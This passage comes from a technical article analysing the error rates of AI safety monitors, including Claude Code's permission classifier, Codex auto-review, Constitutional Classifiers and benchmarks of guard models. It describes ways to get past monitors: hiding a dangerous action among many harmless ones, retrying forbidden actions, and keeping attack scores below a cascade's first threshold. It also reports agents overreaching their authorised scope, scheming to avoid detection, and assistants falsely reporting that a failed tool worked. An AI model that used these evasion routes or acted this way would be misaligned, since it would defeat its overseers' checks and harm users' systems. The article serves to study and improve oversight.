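Some sessions have no user to ask. Claude Code originally ended these sessions when they reached the limit on blocks. According to Anthropic's current documentation, *Choose a permission mode*, the blocked action doesn't run, but the agent now keeps working.

### How auto mode checks an action twice

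Claude Code exempts file reads from the classifier. It also exempts edits inside the project, because the user can review them through version control. Most other actions go to the fast check. The slow check runs only on actions that the fast one flags, and it uses the same model and the same input.

Both checks read the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the contents of files and web pages. Anthropic removes the explanations so that the agent can't persuade the classifier to approve an action, and removes the contents because they may include an attacker's instructions. The classifier did worse on overreaching actions when the team left both in. A version that read only the commands had the lowest miss rate, but it blocked actions that users had clearly asked for.

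Anthropic tested the system on three sets of actions.

| Test set | Error measured | Fast check alone | Both checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions from employees' sessions | FPR | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that overreached | Miss rate | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | Miss rate | 1.8% | 5.7% |

Claude Code blocks an action only if both checks flag it, so the rates multiply:

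overall FPR = FPR of the fast check × share of its false alarms that the slow check keeps

overall recall = recall of the fast check × share of its correct alarms that the slow check keeps.

The slow check therefore confirms about 4.7% (0.4/8.5) of the false alarms it receives. It confirms about 89% (83/93.4) of the correct alarms for overreaching actions and about 96% of those for the synthetic data thefts. When it confirms an overreach alarm, the odds that the alarm is correct rise by a factor of about 19 (89/4.7). If one action in 1,000 overreaches, about 1% of the fast check's alarms are correct, compared with 17% of the alarms that the slow check confirms.

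The slow check improves precision but also dismisses some correct alarms. In a million actions at that base rate, it would remove about 81,000 false alarms and 104 correct ones, or roughly 780 false alarms for each dangerous action let through. That may be a bad trade if a false alarm is only a brief nuisance and the dangerous action deletes a company's database. If one action in 10,000 overreaches, the ratio rises to about 7,800 to one and the trade looks much better. Anthropic doesn't report the base rate, so outsiders can't tell whether the slow check is worth using. However, the fast check alone would block 8.5% of harmless actions, so long sessions would keep reaching the limit of 20 blocks and interrupting the user.

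The miss rates for real overreach are much less certain than the FPRs because they come from only 52 cases. The 6.6% doesn't match any whole number of misses out of 52, so it may be an average over several runs. The slow check's 89% is based on fewer than 50 cases, and the true rate could plausibly be anything from about 78% to 95%. Anthropic also collected the 52 cases from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so the test leaves out overreach that nobody noticed.

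In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a user who wrote "Clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed code change) hadn't mentioned force-pushing, which overwrites the shared history of the code. The team tried to fix this by changing the instructions, but every change made the results worse overall.

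### What a retry changes

When Claude Code blocks an action, it instructs the agent to find a safer way and not to work around the block. The agent therefore usually needs one extra attempt after a false alarm. If each false alarm ended the session instead, even a false positive rate of 0.4% would make long tasks unreliable.

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, works in a similar way. It runs most commands in a sandbox, a restricted area without network access, and a second agent reviews requests to act outside it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the results with a snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. The reviewer checked 720 and denied seven. Codex found a safer path after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three. Even if all seven denials were mistakes, they made up only about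 1% of the requests, and only three interrupted the user. Manual approval would have required an interruption for all 720. The reviewer also missed about 10% of synthetic overreaching actions.

When an alarm is correct, allowing a retry gives the agent another chance to do something dangerous. If it tries three versions of a forbidden action, and each has an independent 17% chance of slipping past the classifier, the chance that at least one succeeds is 43%. Real attempts aren't independent, since the classifier may recognise the same danger each time, but a system that allows retries still needs to limit them. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, notes that agents are designed to look for alternative paths after a denial. Both companies stop the agent after repeated denials.

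### What false alarms do to human reviewers

People pay less attention to alarms as false ones accumulate, so asking a person to check each alarm may not be the safest response. This problem is common in intensive care. *Improving the Safety, Effectiveness, and Efficiency of Clinical Alarm Systems* cites research in which 86% to 99.5% of alarms from patient monitors were false and nurses responded to an average of 150 to 400 alarms per patient per day. In a survey cited by *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses*, 93% of nurses reported that alarm fatigue led to silencing or ignoring alarms.

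Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic. Careful users could also have a high approval rate, since a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of prompts if one in 1,000 were dangerous. But the same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, so they are willing to refuse when they are paying attention. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or pressure to finish the work. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data in which experienced users turned on automatic approval more often but also interrupted the agent more often. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission prompts altogether.

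#### The experiment with paid testers

Anthropic measured the effect directly in the test mentioned earlier, in which people stopped 13.6% of dangerous commands and the classifier stopped 89%. The 1,053 professional testers worked on a coding task in a test environment and knew that someone was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which never actually ran. Anthropic also reports how many commands only the tester or only the classifier stopped, which gives the full breakdown:

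| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| **Tester refused** | 137 | 6 |
| **Tester approved** | 800 | 110 |

Testers stopped six (about 5%) of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed. Requiring approval from both the classifier and a person would therefore have raised recall only from 89.0% to 89.6%, while asking the person about every command.

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. The decline fits alarm fatigue, although testers who reached 50 prompts may have been less careful from the start. Fatigue can explain only part of the failure, since testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early on.

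The experiment probably exaggerates how badly developers do on their own work. The testers had no code of their own to lose and were paid to complete a task. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it published the study to support making auto mode the default.

Anthropic also has some evidence from real work. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), the first independent test of auto mode, used deliberately ambiguous requests.

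People did much better in Yan's (2026) study, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* The 113 participants, none with a professional software background, supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the task. Some approved each action themselves, some relied on an automated reviewer, and some wrote rules in advance. The people who wrote rules stopped about 40% of the overreaching actions (148 of about 245 ran), the people who approved each action stopped about 60%, and the automated reviewer stopped about 54%.

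Yan's participants saw only 18 prompts, and more than a third of the actions were overreach. Anthropic's testers faced one dangerous command in a session that could include more than 50 prompts. The two studies differ in other ways, but both results fit the view that people are useful reviewers when alarms are few and often correct.

#### When more alarms lower recall

The expected-cost rule treats the cost of a false alarm as fixed, but each false alarm can also tire the reviewer, making them more likely to approve the next dangerous case. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated this with 125 mostly difficult agent actions. In one version, the reviewer judges the first 25 alarms perfectly, then becomes two percentage points less reliable with each further alarm, down to a minimum of 20%. Sending every action to this reviewer let 57% of the dangerous ones through. Sending only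 the most suspicious 64% of actions reduced that to 42%, including the dangerous actions the monitor approved without review.

An attacker can exploit the same weakness by hiding one dangerous action among many harmless ones. In the simulation, when the monitor sent 88% of the harmless actions for review, 50 of them were enough for the attack to succeed 40% of the time. When it sent 26%, the attack failed until the attacker added about 100. Turan assumed the fatigue curve instead of measuring it, so these figures show how the mechanism works but can't be used to estimate how many alarms a real person can handle.

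### Cascades that guard chatbots

A second check matters more when an alarm means a refusal. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers block answers that would help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The first version refused 0.38% of real traffic. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor that would have refused 0.05% of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, based on a month of running in the background.

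The new system starts with a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the guarded model's own activations and takes very little compute. When the probe's score passes a threshold, a separate language model reads the whole exchange, and the system uses a weighted average of the two scores to decide whether to refuse. The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to the language model, around 110 times as much as the system finally refuses. The user notices nothing unless the system refuses after this second check, which Anthropic compares to passing a request up to a manager.

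The fall from 0.38% to 0.05% is easy to credit to the cascade, but the paper's comparison of four systems points elsewhere.

| System | Computing cost, relative to the older design | Serious jailbreaks found per 1,000 attempts | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, rebuilt for comparison | 100% | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads request and answer together | 150% | 0.009 | 0.038% |
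| Cascade of two language models | 28% | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Cascade that starts with a probe | 3.5% | 0.005 | 0.050% |

The rebuilt older design refuses only 0.073% of traffic without a cascade, so most of the improvement over 0.38% came from something other than a cascade. Adding a cascade to the single classifier hardly changed the refusal rate. The team also set the thresholds of the first two systems, and of the second classifier in the language-model cascade, to flag 0.1% of a public collection of chats, so the low refusal rates were partly a design choice.

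The cascade mainly saved computation. In the version with two language models, the first uses about a third as much computation per input as the second and passes on about 10% of traffic. The first model still accounts for about 77% of the total computation because it processes all the traffic. Replacing it with a probe cut the system's computation by a factor of about eight.

The evidence on robustness is weaker than it looks in the table. People hired to attack the final system found one serious jailbreak in about 198,000 attempts. With only one jailbreak, the 95% confidence interval for the rate runs from almost zero to about 0.028 per 1,000 attempts, which includes the older design's rate.

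The probe and the language model also tend to make different mistakes. On attempted jailbreaks, their scores were less correlated than those of two language-model classifiers, and averaging the probe's score with the language model's stopped more attacks than either monitor did alone. Claude Code's two checks use the same model and the same text, so they are more likely to make the same mistakes.

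#### Two thresholds instead of one

The Gemini probe for cyberattack requests can work in a different kind of cascade, in which Kramár and colleagues give the probe two thresholds. The system allows prompts that score at or below the lower threshold and raises an alarm for those at or above the upper one. A language model decides on the prompts in between. Skipping the language model for the highest-scoring prompts saves compute, but a harmless prompt that reaches the upper threshold raises an alarm without a second check.

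To choose the thresholds, the team starts by sending every validation prompt to the language model. It then reassigns prompts to the probe step by step, taking them from whichever end of the score range adds the least error (the weighted sum described earlier) per language-model call saved. This gives the lowest error for each number of calls.

The selected probe alone had a weighted error of 2.64% on the test data, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of the language models tested, had 2.04% alone. A cascade that sent about 8% of prompts to Flash had a lower error than either. Another cascade setting had a lower error than Flash at about a fiftieth of its cost. The error bars are wide and mostly overlap, so the savings are better established than the gain in accuracy.

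A second check helps only on the kinds of cases where it is more accurate than the first. Sending more prompts to Flash, the expensive language model, eventually made the results worse because Flash is less accurate than the probe on some kinds of prompts. It wrongly flagged 14% of harmless security questions that resemble attacks, compared with 7% for the probe, and missed 6% of attacks hidden in very long prompts, twice as many as the probe. But it missed only 21% of attacks rewritten to evade detection, compared with 42% for the probe.

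### Misses that a second check cannot recover

A cascade can't catch a case that its first stage lets through, so even a perfect slow check in Claude Code would miss the 6.6% of overreaching actions that the fast check allows. The slow check currently causes more of the misses, because it dismisses about another 10% of all overreaching actions after the fast check has correctly flagged them. Improving the slow check alone could therefore prevent up to about 60% of the misses.

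Lowering the first threshold catches more unsafe cases but sends more traffic to the second stage. When unsafe cases are rare, nearly all of that traffic is false alarms, so the first stage's FPR is almost the same as the share of traffic sent to the second stage. Cunningham and colleagues used a cascade of two language models and set the first threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of known attacks from internal tests, accepting that about 10% of traffic would go to the second model. If people do the second check, an operator can rarely send them anything close to that share.

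With two thresholds, the lower one sets this limit. The Gemini cascade can recover an attack that the probe alone would have missed if the attack's score falls between the thresholds. If the score falls below both, the language model never reads the prompt, so an attacker who gets a score that low doesn't have to fool it, however good it is at spotting rewritten attacks. Reviewing alarms won't reveal these misses, so the operator also has to check a sample of the cases that the first stage allowed.

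## Do the measured error rates hold on new data?

As the email tests showed, a threshold set on one collection of safe cases can give a different FPR on another. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) measured this with seven monitors and two public collections of chats. Each monitor's threshold flagged 1% of 10,000 ordinary prompts from the first collection, WildChat. The same thresholds flagged 2.0% to 3.6% of prompts from the second, LMSYS-Chat-1M. Karne filtered both collections the same way, but 46% of the WildChat prompts were in English, compared with 79% of the LMSYS prompts.

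The choice of calibration data also affects recall. When Karne instead set the thresholds to flag 1% of the LMSYS prompts, the thresholds rose and the monitors missed more harmful requests. Qwen3Guard, one of the guard models, missed 330 of 344, up from 245. A developer could truthfully report an FPR of 1% with either threshold.

Part of such a change comes from the mix of safe cases, because the overall FPR is an average over kinds of safe case, weighted by how common each kind is. Suppose again that a monitor flags 10% of harmless questions about computer security and 0.5% of everything else. If security questions make up 5% of safe traffic, the overall FPR is about 1%. If a new product attracts programmers and that share rises to 20%, the overall FPR rises to 2.4%, even though the FPR for each kind of question is unchanged. Designers can predict this if they have measured each kind separately,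 but not if a kind was missing from their data.

A drop in recall is harder to notice than a rise in FPR. Nearly all traffic is safe, so a higher FPR soon produces extra alarms. Lower recall produces fewer alarms, which looks the same as fewer attacks.

### Failures that the designers did not foresee

Measuring recall on unforeseen failures requires failures that were absent from the monitor's training data. These are hard to find for existing guard models, because developers have trained them on huge collections of known failures. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) therefore trained their own guards for MOOD ("Misalignment Out Of Distribution"), the benchmark they present in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*. They used about 85,000 training conversations that deliberately left out seven kinds of failure. They set each threshold so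 that 1% of 2,160 safe conversations from the same source as the training data scored above it, then measured recall on the seven missing kinds.

The table gives recall for a guard built on the language model Gemma 2 9B. The last column gives recall with two detectors of unfamiliar input added.

| Kind of failure | Guard alone | Guard with both detectors |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar from training | 90.8% | 91.1% |
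| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 70.0% |
| Pretending that a missing or failed tool worked | 0.6% | 0.7% |
| Hiding tool use from the user | 2.8% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| Scheming to avoid detection | 37.1% | 51.4% |
| Extreme flattery | 49.9% | 59.9% |
| Trying to control the user | 82.7% | 89.7% |
| Average of the seven unfamiliar kinds | 31.3% | 39.2% |

Feng and colleagues report averages of 38.8% and 45.7%, but those include the familiar failures. The guard detects less than a third of the unfamiliar ones.

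The worst results may come from the training data, in which tool calls always succeeded and were always labeled "safe". The guard apparently learned that conversations with tool calls are safe, so it did not flag cases where a call failed and the assistant told the user it had worked.

A badly placed threshold can't explain the drop. Only about 22 of the 2,160 safe conversations score above the threshold, so the true FPR on similar conversations could be from about 0.6% to 1.5%. But doubling the FPR to 2% raises the reported average recall only from 38.8% to 44.1%, and halving it to 0.5% lowers recall to 33.7%. Model size doesn't explain the drop either, since a guard three times as large averaged 40.4%.

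Training a guard on more varied data helps it catch some kinds of failure it wasn't trained on, but not others. For each kind of failure, Feng and colleagues trained one guard on all six of the other kinds and compared it with six guards that were each trained on just one of them. They counted a failure as caught by the six if any of them flagged it. The single guard caught 82% of the scheming conversations, compared with 58% for the six together, and 41% of the hidden tool use, compared with 24%. It did worse on jailbreaks, at 61% compared with 69%, and still caught only 2% of the insecure code. The comparison somewhat favours the six guards, because each adds its own false alarms, so variety may help more than these figures suggest.

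These guards are trained much more narrowly than commercial ones, so their recall can't be used to estimate how well a commercial product works. The benchmark is better evidence that high recall on known failures is a poor predictor of recall on new ones.

### Unfamiliar input is not the same as failure

The two added detectors measure how unusual a conversation is, not whether it is harmful. One computes the perplexity of a language model trained on safe conversations, which measures how badly the model predicts the conversation's words. The other uses the guard's internal activations to compute the Mahalanobis distance, which is how far the conversation lies from typical safe ones, adjusted for how much safe conversations vary in each direction. Feng and colleagues added the detectors' scores to the guard's, giving them the largest weight that didn't reduce recall on familiar failures.

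The perplexity detector worked well on flattery, where many words are unusual, but failed on false reports about tools, where a few unusual words barely change the average over a long conversation. At a false positive rate of 0.5%, the detectors' advantage shrank to about two percentage points or less, and monitors for rare failures need even lower false positive rates.

Feng and colleagues translated 500 safe conversations into Swahili to test the detectors on unfamiliar text. The guard alone flagged none of them. With the Mahalanobis detector added, the guard flagged 98.4%, even though the detector's threshold gave a false positive rate of 1% on familiar conversations. Adding 20 Swahili conversations to the detector's training data cut this to 7.6% without reducing recall.

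The repair was easy because the team knew what was wrong. An operator would have to notice the false alarms, confirm that the flagged conversations are harmless, and repeat the process for each unfamiliar language or topic. Even then, 7.6% is far too high for a monitor that refuses requests. The guard's own FPR of zero isn't entirely reassuring either, because the guard may be ignoring Swahili altogether, and the benchmark has no harmful Swahili conversations that would reveal this.

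*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) argues that detecting unfamiliar input is a poor substitute for detecting errors. If a model handles unfamiliar input correctly, the detector raises a false alarm. The model can also get familiar input wrong, and a detector that flags only unfamiliar input will miss that error.

Researchers simulated a perfect detector for image classifiers, one that always correctly identifies whether an image comes from the familiar collection or the unfamiliar one. They tested 27 pairs of collections with two classifiers each. When the unfamiliar images showed objects outside the classifier's categories, every alarm was correct, since the classifier couldn't give a right answer. The detector still missed more than 7% of all errors in most cases. When the unfamiliar images were blurred, brightened or altered by an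 attacker, it missed more errors and also rejected many images that the classifier had labelled correctly.

Even those results overstate the detector's performance, because the test data contained so many images of unknown objects. Suppose a classifier is right about 95% of images of familiar objects and wrong about every unknown one. In a test with 10,000 familiar and 10,000 unknown objects, a detector that flags only the unknown objects, and flags all of them, catches 10,000 of the 10,500 errors, or 95%. If only 1% of images in use show unknown objects, then 10,000 images contain 100 errors on unknown objects and 495 on familiar ones, and the same detector catches 17% of the errors.

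Guérin and colleagues also compared six real monitors and found that the one with the highest recall for actual errors didn't have the highest recall for unfamiliar images. A designer who tests only how well monitors detect unfamiliar images may therefore choose the wrong one. The methods that did little better than chance at finding missed people in Zimmermann and colleagues' camera images were detectors of unfamiliar images.

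The detectors are still useful, since they improved recall on actual failures when Feng and colleagues measured it. But unfamiliar input is often harmless, so an alarm from such a detector is better suited to triggering a second check than a refusal.

### Rules that the monitor never received

A monitor can also fail on ordinary-looking cases if its input lacks the fact that makes them unsafe. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports this failure in the permission checkers of the coding agents Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code. Each agent worked through 128 tasks from Ji and colleagues' benchmark, such as cancelling jobs, restarting services and deleting old files. An answer key lists what the agent may change in each task, and an action that affects anything else counts as out of scope.

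The checkers approved most of the out-of-scope actions: 13 of 24 for Claude Code (54%), 28 of 35 for Qwen Code (80%) and 78 of 84 for Codex (93%). They also blocked 37%, 31% and 10% of the authorised actions, respectively. Qwen Code and Codex therefore blocked a smaller share of out-of-scope actions than of authorised ones. With so few actions, the difference between the two block rates is not statistically significant for any checker, and the results are consistent with random blocking.

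In one task, a user asks an agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets. Under the answer key, the agent may delete only the user's own files, but the request doesn't mention ownership. Another user could make the same request in the same words and want everyone's files deleted. The checker would get the same request and command in both cases, so it would have no basis for scoring them differently, and any threshold would block both or neither.

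For 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions, the rule that decided whether the action was in scope appeared in neither the request nor the output of the agent's earlier commands. Yang and colleagues added the rule in a single statement, such as that the agent may delete only files in the development environment that belong to a named user and a named component. They then resubmitted the recorded actions to the checkers without running them.

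| | Miss rate, original request | Miss rate, rule stated | FPR, original request | FPR, rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Stating the rule reduced both misses and false alarms, whereas moving a threshold reduces one but increases the other. The first column differs from the rates above because the checkers judged the same actions again and gave some different answers. Across three rounds, Claude Code's checker missed 13, 10 and 16 of the same 24 actions.

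Stronger models could not replace the rule. Codex's checker missed 77 of 84 actions with its usual model and 82 with a stronger one. Claude Code's misses fell from ten to one with Claude Opus 5.5, but only because that model refused to complete the slow check and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. Claude Code's false alarms also rose, from 23 to 134 on a separate set of 224 authorised actions.

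Showing a checker the output of earlier commands helped only when it was also given the rule. Yang and colleagues ran nine models through a common procedure and pooled the results. Without the rule, the miss rate was about the same whether the models saw the output (62%) or not (58%). Stating the rule cut it to 9%, and adding the output then cut it to 2%. A command to cancel a job may contain only an identifier, so a checker given the ownership rule still needs more information to determine whose job it is.

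Other misses remained because Codex's checker let a moderate risk rating outweigh a lack of permission. In one run with the rules stated, it rated 30 out-of-scope actions as poorly authorised but only moderately risky, and approved 16 of them.

The improvement is probably close to the best that explicit rules can achieve, since Yang and colleagues took their rules from the answer key, while real users would have to think of them themselves. The rules also helped the agents directly. When the team reran all the tasks with the rules, none of the three agents proposed an out-of-scope action.

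#### A second test, with more detailed rules

Beno (2026), in *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents*, reached a similar result with existing but vague rules. Beno, who works for a company that makes a policy engine for coding agents, tested 23 models as the classifier. Most were decision models, which return a probability for each question and write no text. Each model judged synthetic agent actions against rules such as "permanently deletes data". The models first had only a one-sentence definition of each rule, then also got examples of what the rule covers and what it doesn't.

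With the threshold fixed at 0.5, the examples raised recall on all 23 models, by 5.5 to 26.1 percentage points, and lowered the FPR on 21 of them. For one model, Jev 1.14, recall rose from 89.3% to 98.2%, and the share of harmless actions it interrupted fell from 30.6% to 4.8%. On 16 scenarios written after the first experiments, Jev's recall with the examples was 95.6%, so the gain mostly carried over to new cases. However, this is a weak test because the same procedure produced both sets of scenarios.

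Getting users to state their rules may be harder than getting monitors to follow them. Yan examined the rules from the experiment in which people who wrote rules in advance stopped less overreach than people who approved each action. Participants could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each kind of action, and 114 of the 140 rules were "ask", which gives the monitor nothing to enforce. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead, 133 did so because the participant approved them when asked.

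#### How a 17% miss rate and a 54% miss rate can both be right

In Anthropic's own test, Claude Code's checker missed 17% of real overreaching actions, compared with 54% in Yang and colleagues' first run. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap, since the 95% confidence intervals don't overlap. The checkers ran on different models, but the teams differed more in how they collected the unsafe cases.

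Anthropic's test covers only overreach that somebody had noticed. The benchmark's tasks are deliberately ambiguous, and most of its violations break unwritten rules. On two other test sets, the same product missed 11% of the dangerous commands planted in Anthropic's experiment with paid testers and 7% of synthetic attacks. Anthropic warns against treating the 7% as the miss rate on real traffic.

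The most relevant figure depends on how people use the agent. In the benchmark, agents almost never proposed anything out of scope when the request named its target. But between 31% and 75% of requests that gave only a range of tickets, without saying whose work they meant, led to at least one out-of-scope proposal. Someone who gives vague instructions on shared systems should expect results closer to the benchmark's.

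### Failures that the watched model would have avoided

Even an accurate recall figure can overstate how much harm a monitor prevents, because blocking a dangerous request adds little if the chatbot would have refused it anyway. Misses matter when the chatbot would answer the request, so Karne measured recall on those requests separately.

Karne took 647 harmful requests from public benchmarks and used a language model to write an indirect, a direct and a blunt version of each. The versions differ only in how openly they state the harm. Gemma-4-31B-IT, the monitored model, got eight chances to respond to each version. It answered 340 of the indirect requests at least once, compared with 71 of the direct ones and 12 of the blunt ones.

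The monitors did best on requests that the model refused on its own. At an FPR of 1%, Llama Guard 3 flagged 77% of the 647 direct requests, or about 500. The model answered only 71 of the 647, and the guard flagged 35% of those, or about 25. The 77% is a correct measure of recall, but the model refused about 19 in 20 of the flagged requests anyway.

The table gives recall on the indirect requests at an FPR of 1%. The last three columns show how the misses change with the threshold for the 344 requests that the model refused when they were worded bluntly but answered when they were worded more softly.

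| | Recall, requests the model refuses | Recall, requests it answers | Misses of 344 at 0.1% FPR | At 1% FPR | At 10% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 26% | 4% | 338 | 321 | 272 |
| Qwen3Guard | 55% | 26% | 344 | 245 | 85 |
| WildGuard | 63% | 47% | 298 | 177 | 39 |
| Linear probe | 67% | 21% | 338 | 270 | 107 |

All seven monitors had lower recall on requests that the model answered than on those it refused, at every threshold from 0.1% to 10% FPR. Karne concludes that loosening the threshold doesn't close the gap. It nearly does for WildGuard, whose recall at 10% FPR is only 1.1 times as high on refused requests as on answered ones, but that setting would flag one ordinary prompt in ten. At 0.1% FPR, which is more realistic for rare failures, every monitor in the table misses at least 87% of the 344 requests.

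Two automated graders both judged at least one answer harmful for 86% of the 344 requests, which suggests that the model wasn't simply answering milder requests that a monitor has less reason to flag. Karne also found evidence that monitors tend to miss the requests the model answers because both treat blunt wording as a sign of harm. Shifting Qwen3Guard's internal activations from the pattern typical of indirect wording towards that of blunt wording, without changing the text, raised its recall on the answered requests from 26% to 100%.

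The shared weakness also limits how much a second monitor can help. Karne tried every pair of the seven monitors, raising an alarm if either monitor did and keeping the combined FPR at 1%. No pair missed fewer of the 344 requests than the best single monitor.

Retraining worked better. Karne trained Qwen3Guard on harmful and harmless requests, each in all three wordings, so that wording no longer predicted the label. With the threshold reset to flag 1% of WildChat prompts, recall on the answered requests rose from 24% to 89% on held-out data. But the false positive rate on harmless questions that contain a violent word, such as how to "kill" a computer process, rose from 0.4% to 9.4%. An operator who checked only the WildChat rate would have missed this increase, because the threshold was set to keep that rate at 1%. A further change to the training data and method reduced the false positive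 rate on these questions to 4.8%.

Catching a request that the model refuses still has some value because it can alert the operator to a user who may reword the request until the model answers. It also protects against occasional failures of the model's training, which eight attempts may not reveal. Overall recall is therefore worth reporting alongside recall on the requests the model answers.

The second figure can change with the model being monitored, even if the monitor, its threshold and the users' requests all stay the same. Qwen3-32B answered 482 of the indirect requests, compared with Gemma's 340, so an operator who replaces the monitored model has to measure the figure again.

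## How does the unit being labelled change the error rates?

Recall and FPR are proportions of labelled units, so designers have to choose the unit that receives each label. For text, it can be a token (a word or part of one), a message or a conversation. For an agent, it can be an action or a session, and for a camera, an object, a frame or a drive. The same monitor has different error rates at each level because a large unit contains many small ones, and each is another chance for an error.

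Even small units need a definition. Anthropic tells Claude Code's classifier to treat a chain of shell commands as one action. The classifier once stopped an agent that tried to kill processes on roughly 2,000 pods, the small groups of programs that run on a computing cluster. This attempt counts as one failure if the unit is a session, but about 2,000 if the unit is a pod.

### The chance of at least one alarm

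Suppose a monitor checks *n* harmless actions, and each has a probability *p* of setting off a false alarm, independently of the others. One action passes quietly with probability 1 − *p*, and all of them do with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance of at least one false alarm is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

The average number of false alarms is *n* × *p*, where *n* is the number of actions checked and *p* is the false positive rate per action. Claude Code's rate of 0.4% per action gives a session with 200 checked actions an average of 0.8 false blocks and a 55% chance of at least one. If each false block ended the session instead of causing a retry, more than half of these sessions would fail unnecessarily.

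The formula also gives the FPR per action needed to meet a limit on false alarms per session. Limiting false alarms to 5% of sessions with 200 actions requires an FPR of about 0.026% per action, which is roughly the session limit divided by the number of actions. Cameras need a much lower FPR because they produce many more frames. An hour's drive at ten frames a second has 36,000 frames, so limiting false alarms to 1% of such drives would require an FPR of about 0.00003% per frame if frames were independent. At the 5% FPR that Zimmermann and colleagues used for single images, the same drive would have 1,800 false alarms on average.

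The other rates change too. The table assumes that one action in 1,000 is dangerous, that every session has 200 checked actions, and that errors are independent. A session counts as unsafe if it contains any dangerous action, and as flagged if it contains any alarm.

| | Per action | Per session |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 0.1% | 18% |
| FPR | 0.4% | 55% |
| Recall | 83% | 93% |
| Precision | 17% | 27% |

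Part of the higher recall for sessions comes from false alarms on harmless actions. In a session with one dangerous action and 199 harmless ones, the classifier catches the dangerous action 83% of the time, but 92% of these sessions contain an alarm. In the other 9% of sessions, only harmless actions set off the alarm. Such an alarm still helps if a reviewer then reads the whole session, but if it only blocks the action that triggered it, the dangerous action goes through.

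### Two meanings of "session recall"

Suppose a session contains three dangerous actions, and the classifier has an independent 17% chance of missing each. It misses all three with probability 0.17^3, or about 0.5%, so it catches at least one 99.5% of the time. It catches all three with probability 0.83^3, or only 57%.

A developer could report either figure as session recall. The 99.5% figure is relevant if any alarm stops the session before the harm occurs. The 57% figure is relevant if an alarm blocks only one action and each of the three could do serious damage by itself, such as deleting a different database.

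### When errors cluster

In practice, errors tend to cluster in the same sessions. Clustering doesn't change the average number of false alarms per session, which is 0.8 for 200 actions at a 0.4% false alarm rate, but it lowers the chance that a session has at least one.

At Gusto, a payroll company that uses auto mode, about 10% of sessions include a block, according to Anthropic. If errors were independent and the FPR were 0.4%, false alarms alone would reach that share after about 26 checked actions. Either most sessions are short or the blocks cluster in some sessions. For example, if one session in ten had an FPR of 4% and the rest had none, the overall FPR would be 0.4%. With 200 actions per session, only 10% of sessions would have false alarms, averaging eight each.

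Clustering also brings the two kinds of session recall closer together. In each row of this table, the classifier misses 17% of dangerous actions overall.

| How the misses are spread | Catches at least one of three | Catches all three |
|---|---|---|
| Independently, 17% in every session | 99.5% | 57% |
| 2% in four sessions out of five, 77% in the fifth | 91% | 76% |
| All three or none in each session | 83% | 83% |

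Whatever the pattern, the chance of catching at least one of the three is between 83% and 100%, and the chance of catching all three is between 49% and 83%. In Claude Code, misses are likely to cluster somewhat, because a message that the classifier mistakes for consent stays in the classifier's input when it judges later actions.

The same reasoning applies when several monitors check one case. Feng and colleagues trained five guards and used the highest of their scores. Average recall was 37.1%, compared with 38.8% for a single guard. Five guards with independent errors should catch far more failures than one, but these guards' scores were so highly correlated that they behaved like one guard.

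Designers rarely know how errors cluster, so the formula gives a rough estimate but is a poor way to set a threshold. It is safer to take whole safe sessions and set the threshold from the highest score in each, as Schirmer and colleagues did for text. *E-valuator* (2025), which introduced the sequential tests they used for comparison, found that raw step scores don't generally keep a whole run's false-alarm rate within its limit.

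The drawback of labelling whole sessions is that a session with hundreds of actions supplies only one calibration case. *Budgeted Safety Verification for Streaming Video Generation* (2026) calibrated a video monitor on 112 safe streams, with a target false-alarm rate of 1%. In one test, the rate on new streams was 3.5% (confidence interval 1.4% to 8.7%). The extra alarms only added computation, because a second check cleared every false alarm.

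Whole sessions also differ in length, which can make a weak monitor look strong. A robot that can't finish its task often keeps trying until time runs out, so failed runs tend to be long. *RESCUE* (2026), a study of monitors for robots, tested a signal that counts the steps since the robot last made progress. The signal separated failed runs from successful ones with an AUROC of 97.9%, but correcting for length reduced this to 63.7%.

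### Turning many scores into one

A monitor that scores every token still needs a single decision about the message or session. If *s_j* is the score of token *j*, the common rules are:

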